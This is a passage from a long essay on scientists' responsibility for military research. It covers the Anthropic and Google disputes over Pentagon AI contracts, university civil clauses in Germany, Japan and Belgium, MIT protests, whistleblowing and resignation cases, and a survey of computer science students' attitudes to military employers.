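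He says he discussed his plans with Dean over lunch in March and sent the proposal to Hassabis on 1 April. Hassabis asked him to have two senior policy staff assess it, but by his account they never did. More than 600 employees signed another letter asking Pichai to refuse all classified work. Google signed the deal anyway, and the scientist resigned. He knows of only one other person who left over it.

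Google has defended the agreement, saying that providing its commercial models on industry-standard terms is a responsible way to support national security. It has not publicly answered his account of how it handled the proposal, and he doesn't disclose most of his private conversations, so outsiders can't check much of the story. He may be wrong that Dean could have stopped the deal. He infers from the contract's lack of binding limits that Dean never threatened to leave, but Google might have signed the same contract after such a threat. Google also turned down some military work that year. In February it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest for voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, though its official reason was a lack of resources.

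His criticism of people who signed the 2018 pledge and stayed at Google doesn't depend on those private conversations. He thinks they should explain how staying is consistent with the pledge, say they have changed their minds, or leave. A signer could answer that supplying a general AI model isn't supporting a weapon, just as a steelmaker doesn't support every use of steel. But a steelmaker who had promised not to support a certain gun, and then sold steel to an army building it, would at least owe people an explanation.

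He was also disappointed by researchers outside Google. By his account, the leaders of an international association for safe and ethical AI told a conference in February that they would poll their members on whether to support Anthropic, but never held the poll. Several of these leaders had called for a ban on autonomous weapons for years, but signing a general statement is much easier than opposing a particular government while it is threatening a company.

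### Hypocrisy, naivety and democracy

Companies that limit military use of their AI also have critics outside the Pentagon. Wiblin (2026), a podcast host who has long called for more government oversight of AI, examined charges that Anthropic and its supporters were hypocritical, naive and undemocratic.

The Pentagon bases its case on the charge that Anthropic was undemocratic. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", and wrote that the president and the American people should decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Michael told the court that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. AFPI, a think tank that supported the government in court, accepts that a company may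 criticise the government and decline its business, but says it can't expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Palmer Luckey, who founded the arms company Anduril, said that even a ban on targeting innocent civilians requires somebody to decide who counts as a civilian.

Amodei denies that Anthropic wanted any part in operational decisions and says its limits covered only broad kinds of use. Wiblin replies that hardly anyone would have objected if the Pentagon had simply ended the contract. He thinks a state that forces people to work on projects they oppose is the undemocratic one. He also cites a poll in which nearly twice as many Americans favoured letting AI companies restrict military use as favoured letting the military use AI however it wants.

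A company that sells its product on conditions does not overrule an elected government, because the government can buy from someone else. AFPI's point about embedded products is stronger, because the Pentagon needed months to remove Claude. If officers had to call a supplier during an operation, the supplier would have something close to a veto. That is a good reason for the Pentagon to reject such terms and use several suppliers, but it doesn't justify Hegseth's attempt to ban contractors from all business with the company. The poll doesn't show who should decide, since people can approve of a limit without wanting a company to set it. Congress could answer the objection by writing the limits into law.

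The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen accused people who had wanted government control of AI of hypocrisy, saying that all of them now opposed it. Wiblin answers that people can want a fire chief to have the power to close streets and still object if he uses it to demand bribes. This reply works well for those who wanted the government to make AI safer, but less well for anyone who had argued that elected officials should make these decisions regardless of what they decided. Wiblin admits that a process people support can produce a result they think is harmful.

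Ben Thompson, who writes about the technology business, thought Anthropic was naive. Amodei had compared AI to nuclear weapons, and Thompson argued that no state would let a private company control something so powerful, so the government would try to destroy Anthropic unless it submitted. Wiblin accepts that governments may behave this way but says that does not make it right. He also doubts that fear of private control motivated the government, since officials with that fear would have tried to regulate the whole industry.

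Events have not proved either of them right. The government punished Anthropic as Thompson expected, and the company lost its Pentagon business. But it survived, won one of its two cases, and by April was talking with White House officials about cooperating on a newer model.

### The talks at the United Nations

All these limits depended on what one company would accept. The researchers who signed the 2015 letter had wanted rules for governments. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva since 2014, and in 2016 they decided to set up a group of experts. In 2023 they asked the group to work out the elements of a possible agreement by the end of 2026, without settling whether it would be legally binding. In November 2026 they agreed to start drafting the rules. The United States and Russia have resisted binding rules.

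Human rights groups launched a campaign against "killer robots" in 2013, and governments agreed that year to discuss the subject, before the AI researchers' letter. In 2017, 116 founders of robotics and AI companies urged the UN to act, and Russell showed diplomats a short film in which swarms of tiny drones hunt down students. The researchers made the danger more believable, because they knew what the technology could do and some stood to earn money from it. But the Red Cross and many governments were also pressing for rules, and the wars in Ukraine and Gaza showed how quickly armies were adopting AI, so nobody can say how much difference the researchers made.

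Researchers' advocacy has had clearer effects on employers than on governments. KAIST made a promise within days, and Google left Maven within months and kept its weapons pledge for more than six years. The Geneva talks have produced no agreed rules in twelve years, and because they work by consensus, a single country can block whatever the experts write.

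## Should universities set the rule?

Some universities and public laboratories have rules on military research that are harder to drop than Google's weapons pledge. A *civil clause* commits a university or laboratory to doing only civilian and peaceful research. Under such a clause, a researcher who objects to military work doesn't have to refuse it alone, but colleagues who would gladly have taken the money must follow the rule too.

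More than 70 German universities and research institutions have civil clauses, according to *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities* (Altmann, Amaldi and colleagues, 2025). The paper's contributors, most of them physicists, want to keep these rules.

### From a treaty to a mission statement

The strictest example is CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Under its founding Convention, which governments signed in 1953, CERN "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. Only the member states can change these rules.

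John Ellis, a theoretical physicist who contributed to the paper, describes how CERN applies the rule. One visit to a possible partner ended early because the hosts revealed that they worked on military lasers. CERN turned down another institute after finding that it worked on ballistic missiles. CERN works with some institutes that also do military research, provided a fence separates the military groups from the civilian ones. About 12,000 outside researchers use CERN, and their countries or institutes agree to use the results only for non-military purposes. Ellis admits that CERN can hardly check whether they all do.

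DESY, a large accelerator laboratory in Hamburg, has a weaker rule, because it is in the laboratory's mission statement and no treaty protects it. IMI, a German group that campaigns against militarisation, quotes the rule in German. In English it reads "Our research serves civil and peaceful purposes".

The occupying powers imposed Germany's first civil clause in 1946, when they banned military research at the newly opened Technical University of Berlin because its predecessor had helped to develop the V-2 missile. The university's senate voluntarily reaffirmed the ban in 1991. The University of Bremen became the first in Germany to adopt a clause on its own initiative, in 1986. Disputes about working with arms companies continued, and in 2015 the state parliament wrote the rule into law (Böhm, 2026, *Zeitenwende an Bremer Hochschulen*). Research, teaching and study in Bremen must now serve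 "exclusively peaceful purposes".

A clause is hard to enforce against an individual professor. The German constitution protects the freedom of research, and German law generally lets professors accept outside money if it doesn't interfere with their other duties. In Universität Kassel's podcast *Zivilklausel* (2026), Stephan Theobald, a hydraulic engineer and speaker of the university's senate, says that the university's basic rules can appeal to researchers but cannot forbid anything. Breaches therefore tend to lead to arguments in committees and newspapers rather than penalties.

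Supporters of Kassel's clause wanted to make it stronger. In Zivile Universität Kassel's *Für eine starke Zivilklausel an der Uni Kassel*, a group of employees asked for an ethics commission with elected members from every part of the university and the power to make binding decisions. Such a commission would make the clause much more effective but also much easier to challenge in court.

### Japan's Science Council

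Japanese scientists tried to keep all of their country's universities out of military research. The Science Council of Japan, founded in 1949, represents the country's scholars and advises the government. In 1950 it declared that scientists would never take part in research for war. In 1967 it issued a similar statement about research for military purposes, but neither statement was legally binding.

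For decades the government did little to test that promise. In 2015 the defence ministry's Acquisition, Technology and Logistics Agency began offering grants for research that might help it develop equipment. According to Tatsujiro Suzuki's chapter in the paper by Altmann and colleagues, this was the first time the ministry had funded university projects directly. The programme's budget grew from about 300 million yen to 11 billion yen (roughly $100 million) by 2017.

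The Council responded in March 2017 by reaffirming its two earlier statements. It considered the agency officials' supervision of projects too much government intervention in research. It wanted more money for civilian fields, where researchers could work independently and publish without restrictions. It also advised universities to review proposals that might have military uses. This left the decision to each university, and many discouraged or barred applications.

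In 2018 Hokkaido University withdrew from a project the agency was funding to study how bubbles could reduce drag on ships' hulls. This could save fuel on both cargo ships and warships. The engineers lost a grant for work with an obvious civilian use, though other funders could still pay for it.

By the agency's count, universities submitted 58 applications in 2015, 22 in 2017 and 9 in 2020. The fall began before the Council's 2017 statement, which therefore can't explain all of it, but the controversy probably kept many researchers away. Companies and public institutes made up the difference, and total applications went from 109 in 2015 to 120 in 2020. Japan's universities had mostly stayed out of the programme, but it still had enough applicants, as SDI had when American physicists stayed out.

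The Council's influence then weakened. In October 2020 the prime minister, Yoshihide Suga, refused to appoint six of its 105 nominees for membership. He never gave specific reasons, but several of the six had criticised government legislation, and politicians in his party were attacking the Council over its stance on military research. In 2022 the Council told the government that it was no longer possible to simply divide technologies into dual-use and non-dual-use, but it did not withdraw its 2017 statement.

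University applications rose to 44 in 2024 and 123 in 2025, out of 340 in total. Fear of China and North Korea may have changed some minds, and Japanese universities were also short of money. In June 2025 parliament passed a law to turn the Council from a government body into a separate corporation in October 2026. The government said this would make it more independent. Many scholars feared the opposite, because the prime minister would appoint the auditors who inspect its work.

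### Europe changes direction

The European Union used to fund civilian and military research through separate programmes. Horizon Europe, its main research programme for 2021 to 2027, must by law focus exclusively on civil applications, while the European Defence Fund pays for military projects. In January 2024 the European Commission published a white paper with three options for supporting research with dual-use potential: improving the existing arrangements, dropping the civil-only rule in parts of the next programme, or creating a separate fund for dual-use research. The Commission thought the strict separation made it harder for useful technology to move between civilian and military projects.

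The German Rectors' Conference (HRK), which represents 272 universities, warned in 2024 that the change could take money away from civilian research. When its members adopted *On security-related research and development at universities* on 28 April 2026, HRK was more concerned that universities should get a share of the new money. The resolution describes plans to open the next EU programme to dual-use research. It advises any university whose civil clause conflicts with security research to hold an open discussion aimed at "reaffirming shared values" in a changed world, but does not tell universities to drop their clauses.

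In June 2024, DESY's directors began a discussion about military research. According to IMI, they proposed removing the word "civil" from the mission statement and allowing such research. Opponents started a petition that August, and the dispute was still going on in 2025.

Bavaria went furthest with a state law, in force since August 2024, that allows Germany and its NATO allies to use research results for military purposes. Art. 20 of the BayHIG, the state's higher education act, now prohibits civil clauses, which restrict research to civilian uses. No Bavarian university had one at the time, so the ban only stopped them from adopting one. Under the same law, universities *should* cooperate with the armed forces, and *must* do so if the armed forces ask and the state's science ministry finds it necessary for national security.

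A trade union and many other plaintiffs challenged the law. In its *Entscheidung des Bayerischen Verfassungsgerichtshofs vom 3. März 2026*, the state's constitutional court struck down the duty to cooperate, mainly because only the federal parliament may make laws about defence. It let the general recommendation stand. It dismissed the challenge to the ban on civil clauses as inadmissible because the plaintiffs had not shown how the ban could violate anyone's fundamental rights. Only a university could complain that the ban interfered with its right to govern itself, and none had joined the case. The court did not decide whether universities have a right they could enforce in this way.

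In Kassel, in the neighbouring state of Hesse, the university itself changed the rule. Its old clause committed research and teaching exclusively to peaceful goals and said they should serve civilian purposes. According to Zivile Uni Kassel's *Zivilklausel Uni Kassel* (2026), a press release from the employees' group, 82% of students who voted in a ballot wanted to keep the clause, and hundreds of staff, including almost 50 professors, had signed a petition. The senate still voted for the change on 4 November, according to dpa-AFX's *Uni Kassel ändert Zivilklausel* (2026). The draft before it had removed the explicit reference to civilian purposes. Students occupied a lecture hall, and the police ended the occupation early the next morning, according to Universität Kassel's *Kurzzeitige Hörsaalbesetzung beendet* (2026).

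Bremen may be the next state to lose its civil clause. On 3 December the opposition CDU and FDP announced that they would challenge it in court. Böhm reports that the science minister, Henrike Müller of the Greens, also wants to abolish the clause, although she had proposed writing it into law in 2015.

### The case for dropping civil clauses

Bavaria's government told the court that Russia's attack on Ukraine had shown that Germany needed strong armed forces again. The constitution provides for military defence, and the army depends on universities for knowledge and trained specialists. Universität Bayern, the association of the state's universities, had broadly accepted this in a joint comment on the draft law, agreeing with the government's view of the threat and the need for a cooperative attitude towards the army. HRK adds that universities cover every subject from engineering to the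 study of disinformation, so a country that leaves them out cannot make full use of its publicly funded research.

The government also presented its law as a defence of academic freedom, calling it a "ban on a ban" that leaves each professor free to do military research or to avoid it. A university may still focus mainly on civilian research, as long as it doesn't forbid military research. In Bayerischer Landtag's *Protokollauszug 26. Plenum* (2024), one supporter of the bill called civil clauses a relic of illusory security. He argued that a university restricts its own freedom when it rules out some directions of research, and pointed out that the main association of German professors had called such clauses unconstitutional in 2014.

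Theobald, who says he has never done arms research and never will, similarly worried that people inside and outside the university took Kassel's clause for a ban, which he thought the constitution did not allow. He also wanted to protect researchers from politicians. If a future minister told him to stop studying the effects of climate change, he could refuse because his freedom to choose his subject is protected. He didn't want universities to weaken that protection by telling colleagues what they may study.

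His other reason was dual use. A thermal camera on a drone can find people lost in a forest or soldiers to attack. The camera detects heat in either case, so he thinks nobody can classify research on it as civilian or military until someone uses it. He also disagrees with defenders of the old clause who think deterrence does nothing to keep the peace.

### The case for keeping them

The Science4Peace paper starts from German history. Many scientists served the Nazi war effort without asking what their work was for, and the first civil clauses were meant to prevent a repeat. That explains why Germany has so many civil clauses, but it doesn't show that they are right for a democracy whose neighbours now want it to rearm.

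Their practical arguments are stronger. DESY depends on foreign partners, and Russia paid about 27% of the construction costs of the European XFEL, a giant X-ray laser that DESY operates. Alexander Glazov, a physicist at the laboratory, doubts that foreign governments would invest in such machines again if DESY did military research. He expects that DESY would have to restrict access to its buildings and results, and that spies would target its staff. He also fears that an enemy could treat the laboratory, in the middle of Hamburg, as a military target.

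CERN has a civilian mission and has brought together scientists from countries that were enemies, including India and Pakistan. But after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, CERN let its agreements with Russian and Belarusian institutes expire in 2024, and DESY forbade its scientists to publish with Russian colleagues. Altmann and colleagues condemn both decisions. The two cases suggest that a civil clause makes cooperation easier but can't protect it from a war.

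The paper's best argument is about the pressure researchers would face without civil clauses. It cites FONAS, an association of German-speaking scientists who work on disarmament, which warns that each scientist would then have to make these ethical decisions alone, while money and careers increasingly favoured military subjects. Many DESY physicists chose the laboratory because its work was civilian. If that changed, they would have to accept the change or leave after spending much of their careers there.

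In Kassel, Stefan Stache, a trade union member of the senate, answered Theobald's point about dual use by saying it was nothing new that armies can use civilian goods, and that what matters is the purpose of the research. He is right that purposes often differ even when the technology is the same. A university can read a contract and see whether the work is meant to help rescue teams find lost hikers or to help a drone attack soldiers. Theobald's objection is stronger against any attempt to control how the research is used years later. Altmann and colleagues themselves accept that civil clauses can't prevent military use of civilian research, and claim only that the clauses make military research harder.

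### MIT in 1969 and 2024

American universities rarely have civil clauses, but people at MIT have argued about military research for more than half a century. On 4 March 1969, during the Vietnam War, many scientists and students there stopped their research for a day to hold public discussions about the misuse of science. Graduate students had started planning the stoppage, and the professors who joined them founded the Union of Concerned Scientists. The professors' statement called for "turning research applications away from the present emphasis on military technology" and towards environmental and social problems.

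Protesters soon concentrated on MIT's Instrumentation Laboratory, which Charles Stark Draper had founded. It designed guidance systems for the Apollo Moon missions and the Navy's nuclear missiles. The laboratory and Lincoln Laboratory, MIT's other big centre for military research, together accounted for about half of the institute's budget.

MIT's president, Howard Johnson, appointed a panel of professors, students and others to decide what to do. Most members wanted MIT to keep both laboratories, shift them towards civilian work and have a committee review new projects. Noam Chomsky, a linguist on the panel who opposed the war, also wanted to keep them. He thought that separating them from MIT would only move the weapons work out of sight, where students could no longer argue about it.

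MIT could not find enough civilian money to convert the Instrumentation Laboratory. In November 1969, demonstrators tried to block the laboratory's entrance until police drove them away. Johnson decided in 1970 to separate the laboratory from the university. MIT kept Lincoln Laboratory, but the Instrumentation Laboratory became the independent Draper Laboratory in 1973 and went on designing guidance for submarine missiles.

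The separation ended MIT's responsibility for the guidance work, but the work continued. This was a partial success for people who mainly wanted a university without missile laboratories, but it did almost nothing to reduce the number of accurate nuclear missiles. MIT also lost whatever influence it might have had over the laboratory.

In spring 2024, during the war in Gaza, students set up a protest camp at MIT and demanded that it stop accepting research money from Israel's defence ministry. They counted more than $11 million in such grants since 2015, a tiny part of MIT's research income over those years. Majorities in an undergraduate referendum and a graduate student union vote supported ending the ties. The president, Sally Kornbluth, refused to cancel professors' projects, citing academic freedom. Police cleared the camp on 10 May and arrested ten people.

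The 2024 protesters made a narrower demand than those of 1969. Their main demand was about one foreign government's conduct in a war, although MIT receives far more money from the Pentagon than from that government. Their reasoning was closer to the Colorado State refusal than to a civil clause. Kornbluth's answer would protect almost any legal grant from any government, so it does not address the claim that this sponsor was committing serious crimes.

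### Whose freedom?

Academic freedom usually means that researchers may choose their questions and publish their answers, but it doesn't normally entitle them to money from every sponsor. Several schools of public health refuse grants from tobacco companies, and professors there can still study smoking with other money. A ban on defence ministry grants would work the same way, but would restrict researchers much more in fields such as robotics, where there may be little other money.

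A German civil clause instead limits the purpose of research, so a strictly enforced one would stop an engineer from improving a missile even if she paid for everything herself. This limits what she may study more directly, and the objection from academic freedom is strongest here. But by Theobald's own account, Kassel's clause could not forbid anyone from doing anything. If so, it can't have taken away anyone's legal freedom, though some researchers may have avoided projects because they believed it was a ban.

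The Bavarian judges held that banning civil clauses makes individual researchers freer, because each can still limit her own work to civilian purposes. This is true of a professor with a permanent post, but less true of a doctoral student whose supervisor has just signed a contract with the army, or of a professor whose department expects her to replace a civilian grant that has ended. They have the same legal rights as before but fewer real choices. Kuipers refused military money partly because students and postdocs would have depended on it.

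Suppose a department has 100 researchers. Sixty would never do military work, 25 would like to, and 15 would rather not but would give in to pressure. A ban would protect the 15 from that pressure but stop the 25 from doing work they want to do. Nobody knows the real numbers in most departments, and the student ballot in Kassel doesn't reveal them, since most students will never apply for a grant. A ban looks much better if the 15 can't be protected in any other way.

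### Compromises

Many American universities forbid or restrict secret research on campus. MIT, for example, keeps its classified work at Lincoln Laboratory. This kind of rule is fairly easy to enforce, because a contract has to state whether the researchers may publish. It protects students, who need publications to get jobs, and lets outsiders see what the university does. It also excludes much weapons research without mentioning weapons. The professor in the drone example could take his first Navy grant, but he probably couldn't fit his algorithm to the Navy's missile, because the Navy would probably not let him publish that work. The rule would still allow him to develop a better method of aiming artillery if he could publish it.

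A ban on *weapons* research would rule that out and still permit an army grant for malaria research. The university would have to judge purposes, as with Carnegie Mellon's "Crusher", but it could do so one contract at a time. From the 1990s, Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, effectively barred government money for military research at civilian institutions. In 2018 it began to allow such funding if the research did not support offensive weapons, a milder rule than a ban on all weapons research. It has since relaxed the rules further. If Forge is right that no weapon is inherently defensive, a rule against all weapon design is easier to apply consistently than one against only offensive weapons.

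A university can also decide which collaborations to allow based on the partner. Since December 2024 the Université catholique de Louvain, in French-speaking Belgium, has reviewed its international collaborations, and it reportedly stops those with dual-use potential that involve partners in countries with serious human rights problems. Its list of these countries includes Iran, Israel and Russia. This policy would have given the MIT protesters much of what they wanted, but it requires university officials to judge foreign governments, and they may find it much harder to put their own country on the list.

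HRK suggests shared, secure research centres for those who want to do military work, so that universities need not guard their own buildings. The *Thesenpapier Militarisierung der Forschung*, a German discussion paper, is more sceptical of military research but also calls for any such projects to be kept in separate units and disclosed to employees, which would let staff know what they were being asked to join. Separation has limits, as Draper's laboratory showed, and a separate centre can still shift a university's research towards military questions, as Rohde fears at Michigan. HRK also notes that young researchers may find it hard to build a career on work they can't publish freely.

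Disclosure would help the 15 reluctant researchers only if they could afford to say no. A university could promise that nobody has to work on a military project, and that it will find another salary for any student or postdoc who leaves one. If 50 junior researchers worked on these projects and one in ten objected, the university would need five replacement salaries. That would cost much less than giving up all the grants, and the 25 researchers who wanted the work could still do it.

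## What an individual researcher can do, and what it costs

A researcher whose university doesn't promise to replace lost salary has to work out how much she can risk by objecting. She has many options short of refusing the money, ranging from things that take an afternoon to things people have lost their jobs for doing.

### Before signing

Asking the programme manager what the money is for takes little effort and carries little risk. A researcher can ask which military office wants the results, whether a company or military unit has already agreed to take them over, and whether applied research money (6.2) is likely to follow. Even a doctoral student can ask, and the best time is before the full proposal, when nobody's salary depends on the answer. The call for proposals may also help, since Widder and colleagues found battlefield uses listed in calls for basic research. But a programme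 manager's answer isn't binding, and a DARPA manager will probably have left within a few years.

She can also refuse work that she isn't free to publish. Under a 2010 policy, the Pentagon doesn't normally restrict publication of basic research, or of applied research on a university campus, unless the research is classified or a law requires the restriction. Most university researchers can therefore insist on openness without losing much money. Like a university's ban on secret research, this protects students and keeps the work visible, but it also lets missile makers read the papers.

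The university's contracts office can try to remove restrictions from a draft contract, such as a clause that requires the agency's approval before each paper or one that keeps foreign students off the project. The agency may agree if it badly wants the professor, but it can refuse to negotiate with a first-time applicant. Even a famous professor is unlikely to get a promise that the military won't use her results. The Bayh–Dole Act of 1980 gives the US government a free licence to use inventions that universities make with federal money. This also applies to civilian grants, so the Navy can use an invention that the NSF paid for.

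Changing funder or subject is harder. An application to a civilian agency can take most of a year and may fail, and a new subject can take several years to learn. Stuart Parkinson, interviewed in Scientists for Global Responsibility's *Alternatives to militarism during your scientific career* (2026), went from arms engineer to climate scientist. A move like his is easiest for someone with savings or a permanent post. It ends the researcher's own part in the work, but how much harm it prevents depends on who replaces them.

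### Taking the money and speaking

A researcher with a military grant can still criticise the military in public. But the University of Michigan's staff guide, *Faculty Researchers Engaging in Policy Activities*, says recipients of federal money generally can't use it to lobby officials for more funding or to influence legislation. The guide's detailed example comes from the health department, but a 1989 law bars anyone from using federal money to lobby for a federal grant or contract, including one from the Pentagon.

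These rules restrict how she uses the grant but leave her free to think and say what she likes. A Michigan professor with Navy money could call her senator on her own time, from her own phone, to ask for a treaty on autonomous weapons. She could sign an open letter with her title, provided it wasn't on university letterhead and didn't suggest that she spoke for Michigan. Deans and department chairs can also speak as individuals, but they have to be more careful because the university adopted a policy in 2024 against official statements on most political questions.

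The Supreme Court ruled in 2013, in a case about AIDS charities, that the government can't make American organisations adopt its views as a condition of funding. That ruling would help a researcher fight a written ban on criticism, but not do much if a programme manager quietly preferred someone else's next proposal. The official who complained to Thurston's generation about biting the hand that fed them might have done that. A scientist with a security clearance has even less freedom, because she can't discuss secret work and may have to submit her drafts for review.

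Critics who have worked with the military can be especially persuasive because they are hard to dismiss as opponents of all military work. The computer scientist David Parnas had advised the military for more than ten years when he joined a panel on SDI, Reagan's missile shield, for $1,000 a day. The Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits ‘Star Wars’ Panel* reported that he spent two weeks writing papers on the technical problems, then resigned and said he would stake his professional reputation on the research failing. He gave up the fee but was still a professor in Canada, which made it easier for him to be blunt.

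### Pledges and complete refusal

Joining a pledge draws more attention than refusing alone and is usually safer, because an agency can't easily punish most of a department. The main weakness of pledges is that people can sign without giving anything up, as many physicists did with the pledge to refuse Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) funding.

Besides signing, the physicist Charles Schwartz announced that he would stop teaching courses for physics majors, as a further way of not cooperating with the arms race, according to Sojourners' *Defying the Laws of Physics*. A junior lecturer who tried this would probably lose her job, and her refusal would also do some harm to students who wanted to become physicists.

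Students risk less if they act through a club. The *Military Ethics Screening Policy* of Oliners for Palestine, a group at an American engineering college, sorts sponsors into red, yellow and green. A red sponsor either depends mainly on military or police contracts or is among the world's 100 largest arms companies. It also supplies those customers with technology and contributes to human rights violations. The group rates Boeing red and would refuse its sponsorship and recruitment events. It rates Microsoft yellow, and admits that members often can't avoid such companies. With the ratings, each student doesn't have to investigate every employer, but they apply to whole companies, so Boeing is red even for an engineer who wants to make airliners quieter.

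Refusing all military money, as Kuipers does, sends the clearest message, but it also rules out harmless and useful projects. Researchers in fields with other funders give up little by refusing, but doing so could end a career in robotics.

### Reporting wrongdoing

In February 1996 Nira Schwartz, an engineer at the American defence contractor TRW, told the company that software it was developing could not pick out the features needed to tell a warhead from other objects. She demanded that TRW inform the Pentagon. TRW fired her, according to a later account by the Government Accountability Office. She sued the company and took her allegations of fraud to Congress.

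Two members of Congress asked GAO to investigate in 2000. Subrata Ghoshroy, who had spent nearly twenty years in defence research, did much of the technical analysis. He studied a 1997 flight test of a Boeing infrared sensor, which observed a mock warhead and decoys. In a letter to Congressman Howard Berman, Ghoshroy (2005) wrote that the sensor had worked so badly that the test was probably invalid. He accused GAO's lawyers of changing the question from whether the contractors had falsified results to whether they had disclosed the main ones. GAO concluded in its 2002 report that the contractors had disclosed the main results.

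Ghoshroy held a fairly junior post, which became permanent only in September 2001. He signed the report although he disagreed with it. He then complained to the head of GAO, gave evidence to its inspector general and asked for an outside review, which the head refused. He wrote to Congressman Howard Berman more than three years after his first complaint. Berman's office released the 41-page letter and called it "shocking and comprehensive" in *GAO Analyst Confides to Congressman Berman* (2006).

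GAO (2006) replied that three internal reviews had found no support for his allegations, that its other technical staff disagreed with him, and that he had signed the report himself. It said the flight was an early test of whether the sensor could collect data, not whether the software could find a warhead. Outside experts hired by GAO found that the cooling system had failed but that the sensor's design was sound. GAO conceded that it had communicated badly with Congress about the change in the question.

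The two sides agreed on many of the facts. GAO acknowledged in its reply that the contractors based their claim of success on about a third of the signals the sensor had collected, and that they reported this in April 1998, more than nine months after the flight. Ghoshroy considered this deception, while GAO considered it adequate disclosure. He was right that the reviews were not fully independent, since the head of GAO appoints its inspector general, but that doesn't prove there was a cover-up.

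Ghoshroy faced much milder consequences than Schwartz. GAO gave him two leaves of absence, one of which he spent at Harvard, and by April 2006 he was directing a programme at MIT on nuclear dialogue between India and Pakistan, according to The Harvard Crimson. Because he had signed the report, GAO could easily answer his criticism, so anyone in his position would do well to put their dissent in writing before the report comes out.

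US law now bars defence contractors and universities with Pentagon grants from punishing employees who tell Congress or certain officials about fraud, gross waste or dangers to public safety. It doesn't protect an employee who complains that a lawful weapon is immoral. Most objections scientists have raised to military research are of that kind.

### Resigning

Joseph Rotblat, the Polish physicist who later proposed an oath for graduates, joined the Manhattan Project because he feared a German bomb. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls a dinner in March 1944 at which General Groves said the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an American ally. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, recorded in 1989, he said James Chadwick, who led the British team, told him in October 1944 that Germany was not working on a bomb. Rotblat then decided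 to leave the project.

Security officers responded by accusing him, in a thick file, of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat could show that they had the details wrong, and they let him go on condition that he told nobody his reason for leaving. The official story was that he was worried about his wife, who was still in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. On the way, a box containing his research notes and letters disappeared from a train.

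Rotblat published this account forty years later, and it may be too simple. His biographer, Brown (2025), calls the circumstances "far more complicated" but "no less noble" in *The physicist who fought war and cancer*. Wellerstein (2012) reports Brown's argument that officials pushed Rotblat out in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*. Rotblat had kept his Polish citizenship, and Chadwick wanted to remove foreigners from the British team during a dispute with Groves over French scientists. *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) also points to papers that are inconsistent with parts of his story. He may well have wanted to leave for moral reasons while his superiors had their own reasons to let him go.

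His departure didn't delay the bomb, and because he had to hide his reason, it couldn't persuade anyone else to leave. Some colleagues who had also joined out of fear of Germany told him they stayed to see whether the physics worked. Others thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers.

Rotblat's career survived. Chadwick wanted his knowledge of particle accelerators in Liverpool, where Rotblat helped rebuild the physics department. Rotblat suffered more for leaving nuclear physics altogether in 1950, when he moved to a London medical college to work on medical uses of radiation. Chadwick had warned him that the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, would never elect him if he went, and it did not elect him until he was 86.

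Richard Ruquist had worked on missile defence since 1966, at first in the hope that a shield would make nuclear warheads obsolete, but his own analyses convinced him that putting one in space was a terrible mistake. On 28 February 1987 he resigned from a major SDI contractor so that he could criticise the programme in public. Ruquist (1988), in *Why I Walked Away From Star Wars*, wrote that the decision had "profoundly affected me, my family, and my career". By then he had also written for Science for the People (1988), a left-wing science magazine. He knew the subject far better than most critics, but Congress had already cut three of the administration's budget requests for SDI before he resigned, so he probably had little influence on its funding.

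Resigning is much safer with another job waiting. Peter Hagelstein, who created the basic theory for SDI's X-ray laser, left the Livermore weapons laboratory in 1986 for a non-military post at MIT. *'Star Wars' Project Dealt Blow as Key Scientist Quits* (Associated Press, 1986) reported that scientists called his departure a severe blow to the project. Hagelstein declined to give his reasons, so nobody could treat his leaving as an argument against the weapon. The Google DeepMind scientist who resigned in 2026 did explain his reasons, but hardly anyone followed him.

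### What computer science students would refuse

Most people choose between these options for the first time when they look for a job. For *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026), Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States. Respondents ranked what mattered to them in a job and listed the large technology companies they had applied to. They also said how they felt about an employer using their work for military purposes, and about four other issues, such as privacy and the environment. The researchers asked respondents whose concerns seemed to conflict with their applications to explain.

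Of the 114 who answered the military question, 47% had no concern. Another 23% would avoid teams that directly supply the military, 18% would also avoid teams that might do so indirectly, and 12% would refuse to apply to any company that supplies the military. Men were much more likely than other respondents to have no concern. On average, students ranked pay first and ethical concerns last among the six considerations listed. 65% had applied to at least one of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft.

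The students gave many of the same justifications as older scientists. Some said the company would hire someone else, or that managers and legislators were responsible. Those worried about military work often said it depended on what their own team did. Others needed the money, and one wrote, "I literally will take an internship from Satan" to avoid homelessness. Some did not think they needed an excuse, and one said it would be an honour to serve their country.

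Abdalla and colleagues see a gap between the students' values and their choices, but some of these answers are consistent. A student who objects only to working on weapons can apply to Google's maps team without contradicting herself. The sample was also small and self-selected. Only 12 final-year students and graduates answered the follow-up question about whether they knew of the companies' military work, and half of them hadn't known.

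The survey also suggests that objectors may keep quiet because they underestimate how many others agree with them. Among final-year students and recent graduates, 30% chose one of the two stronger objections to military work, but they thought that only 17% of people in their field would. A pledge could correct that impression. Speaking up still seemed risky to at least one student, who helped Abdalla and colleagues with the study and asked not to be named for fear of harming their career.

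### What a professor owes junior researchers

A professor who gives up a defence grant usually keeps her salary. Her doctoral student may lose a stipend, tuition fees and a thesis topic, and a foreign postdoc may lose the right to stay in the country. Both will need a reference from her, so they can find it hard to object to her decision, even if she would have listened sympathetically.

Before students join a military-funded project, the professor should tell them who pays, what the funder hopes to do with the results, whether it has to approve papers and when the money runs out. She should tell them again if the purpose changes, as it did when Baez's yacht-race problem became "combat search and rescue". If a student then wants to leave, the professor owes the student a fair reference, time to find other work and, if possible, another source of pay. A professor with four students on defence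 money and only one civilian-funded place can't promise all of them another source of pay, so she needs to ask her department for help before she hires.

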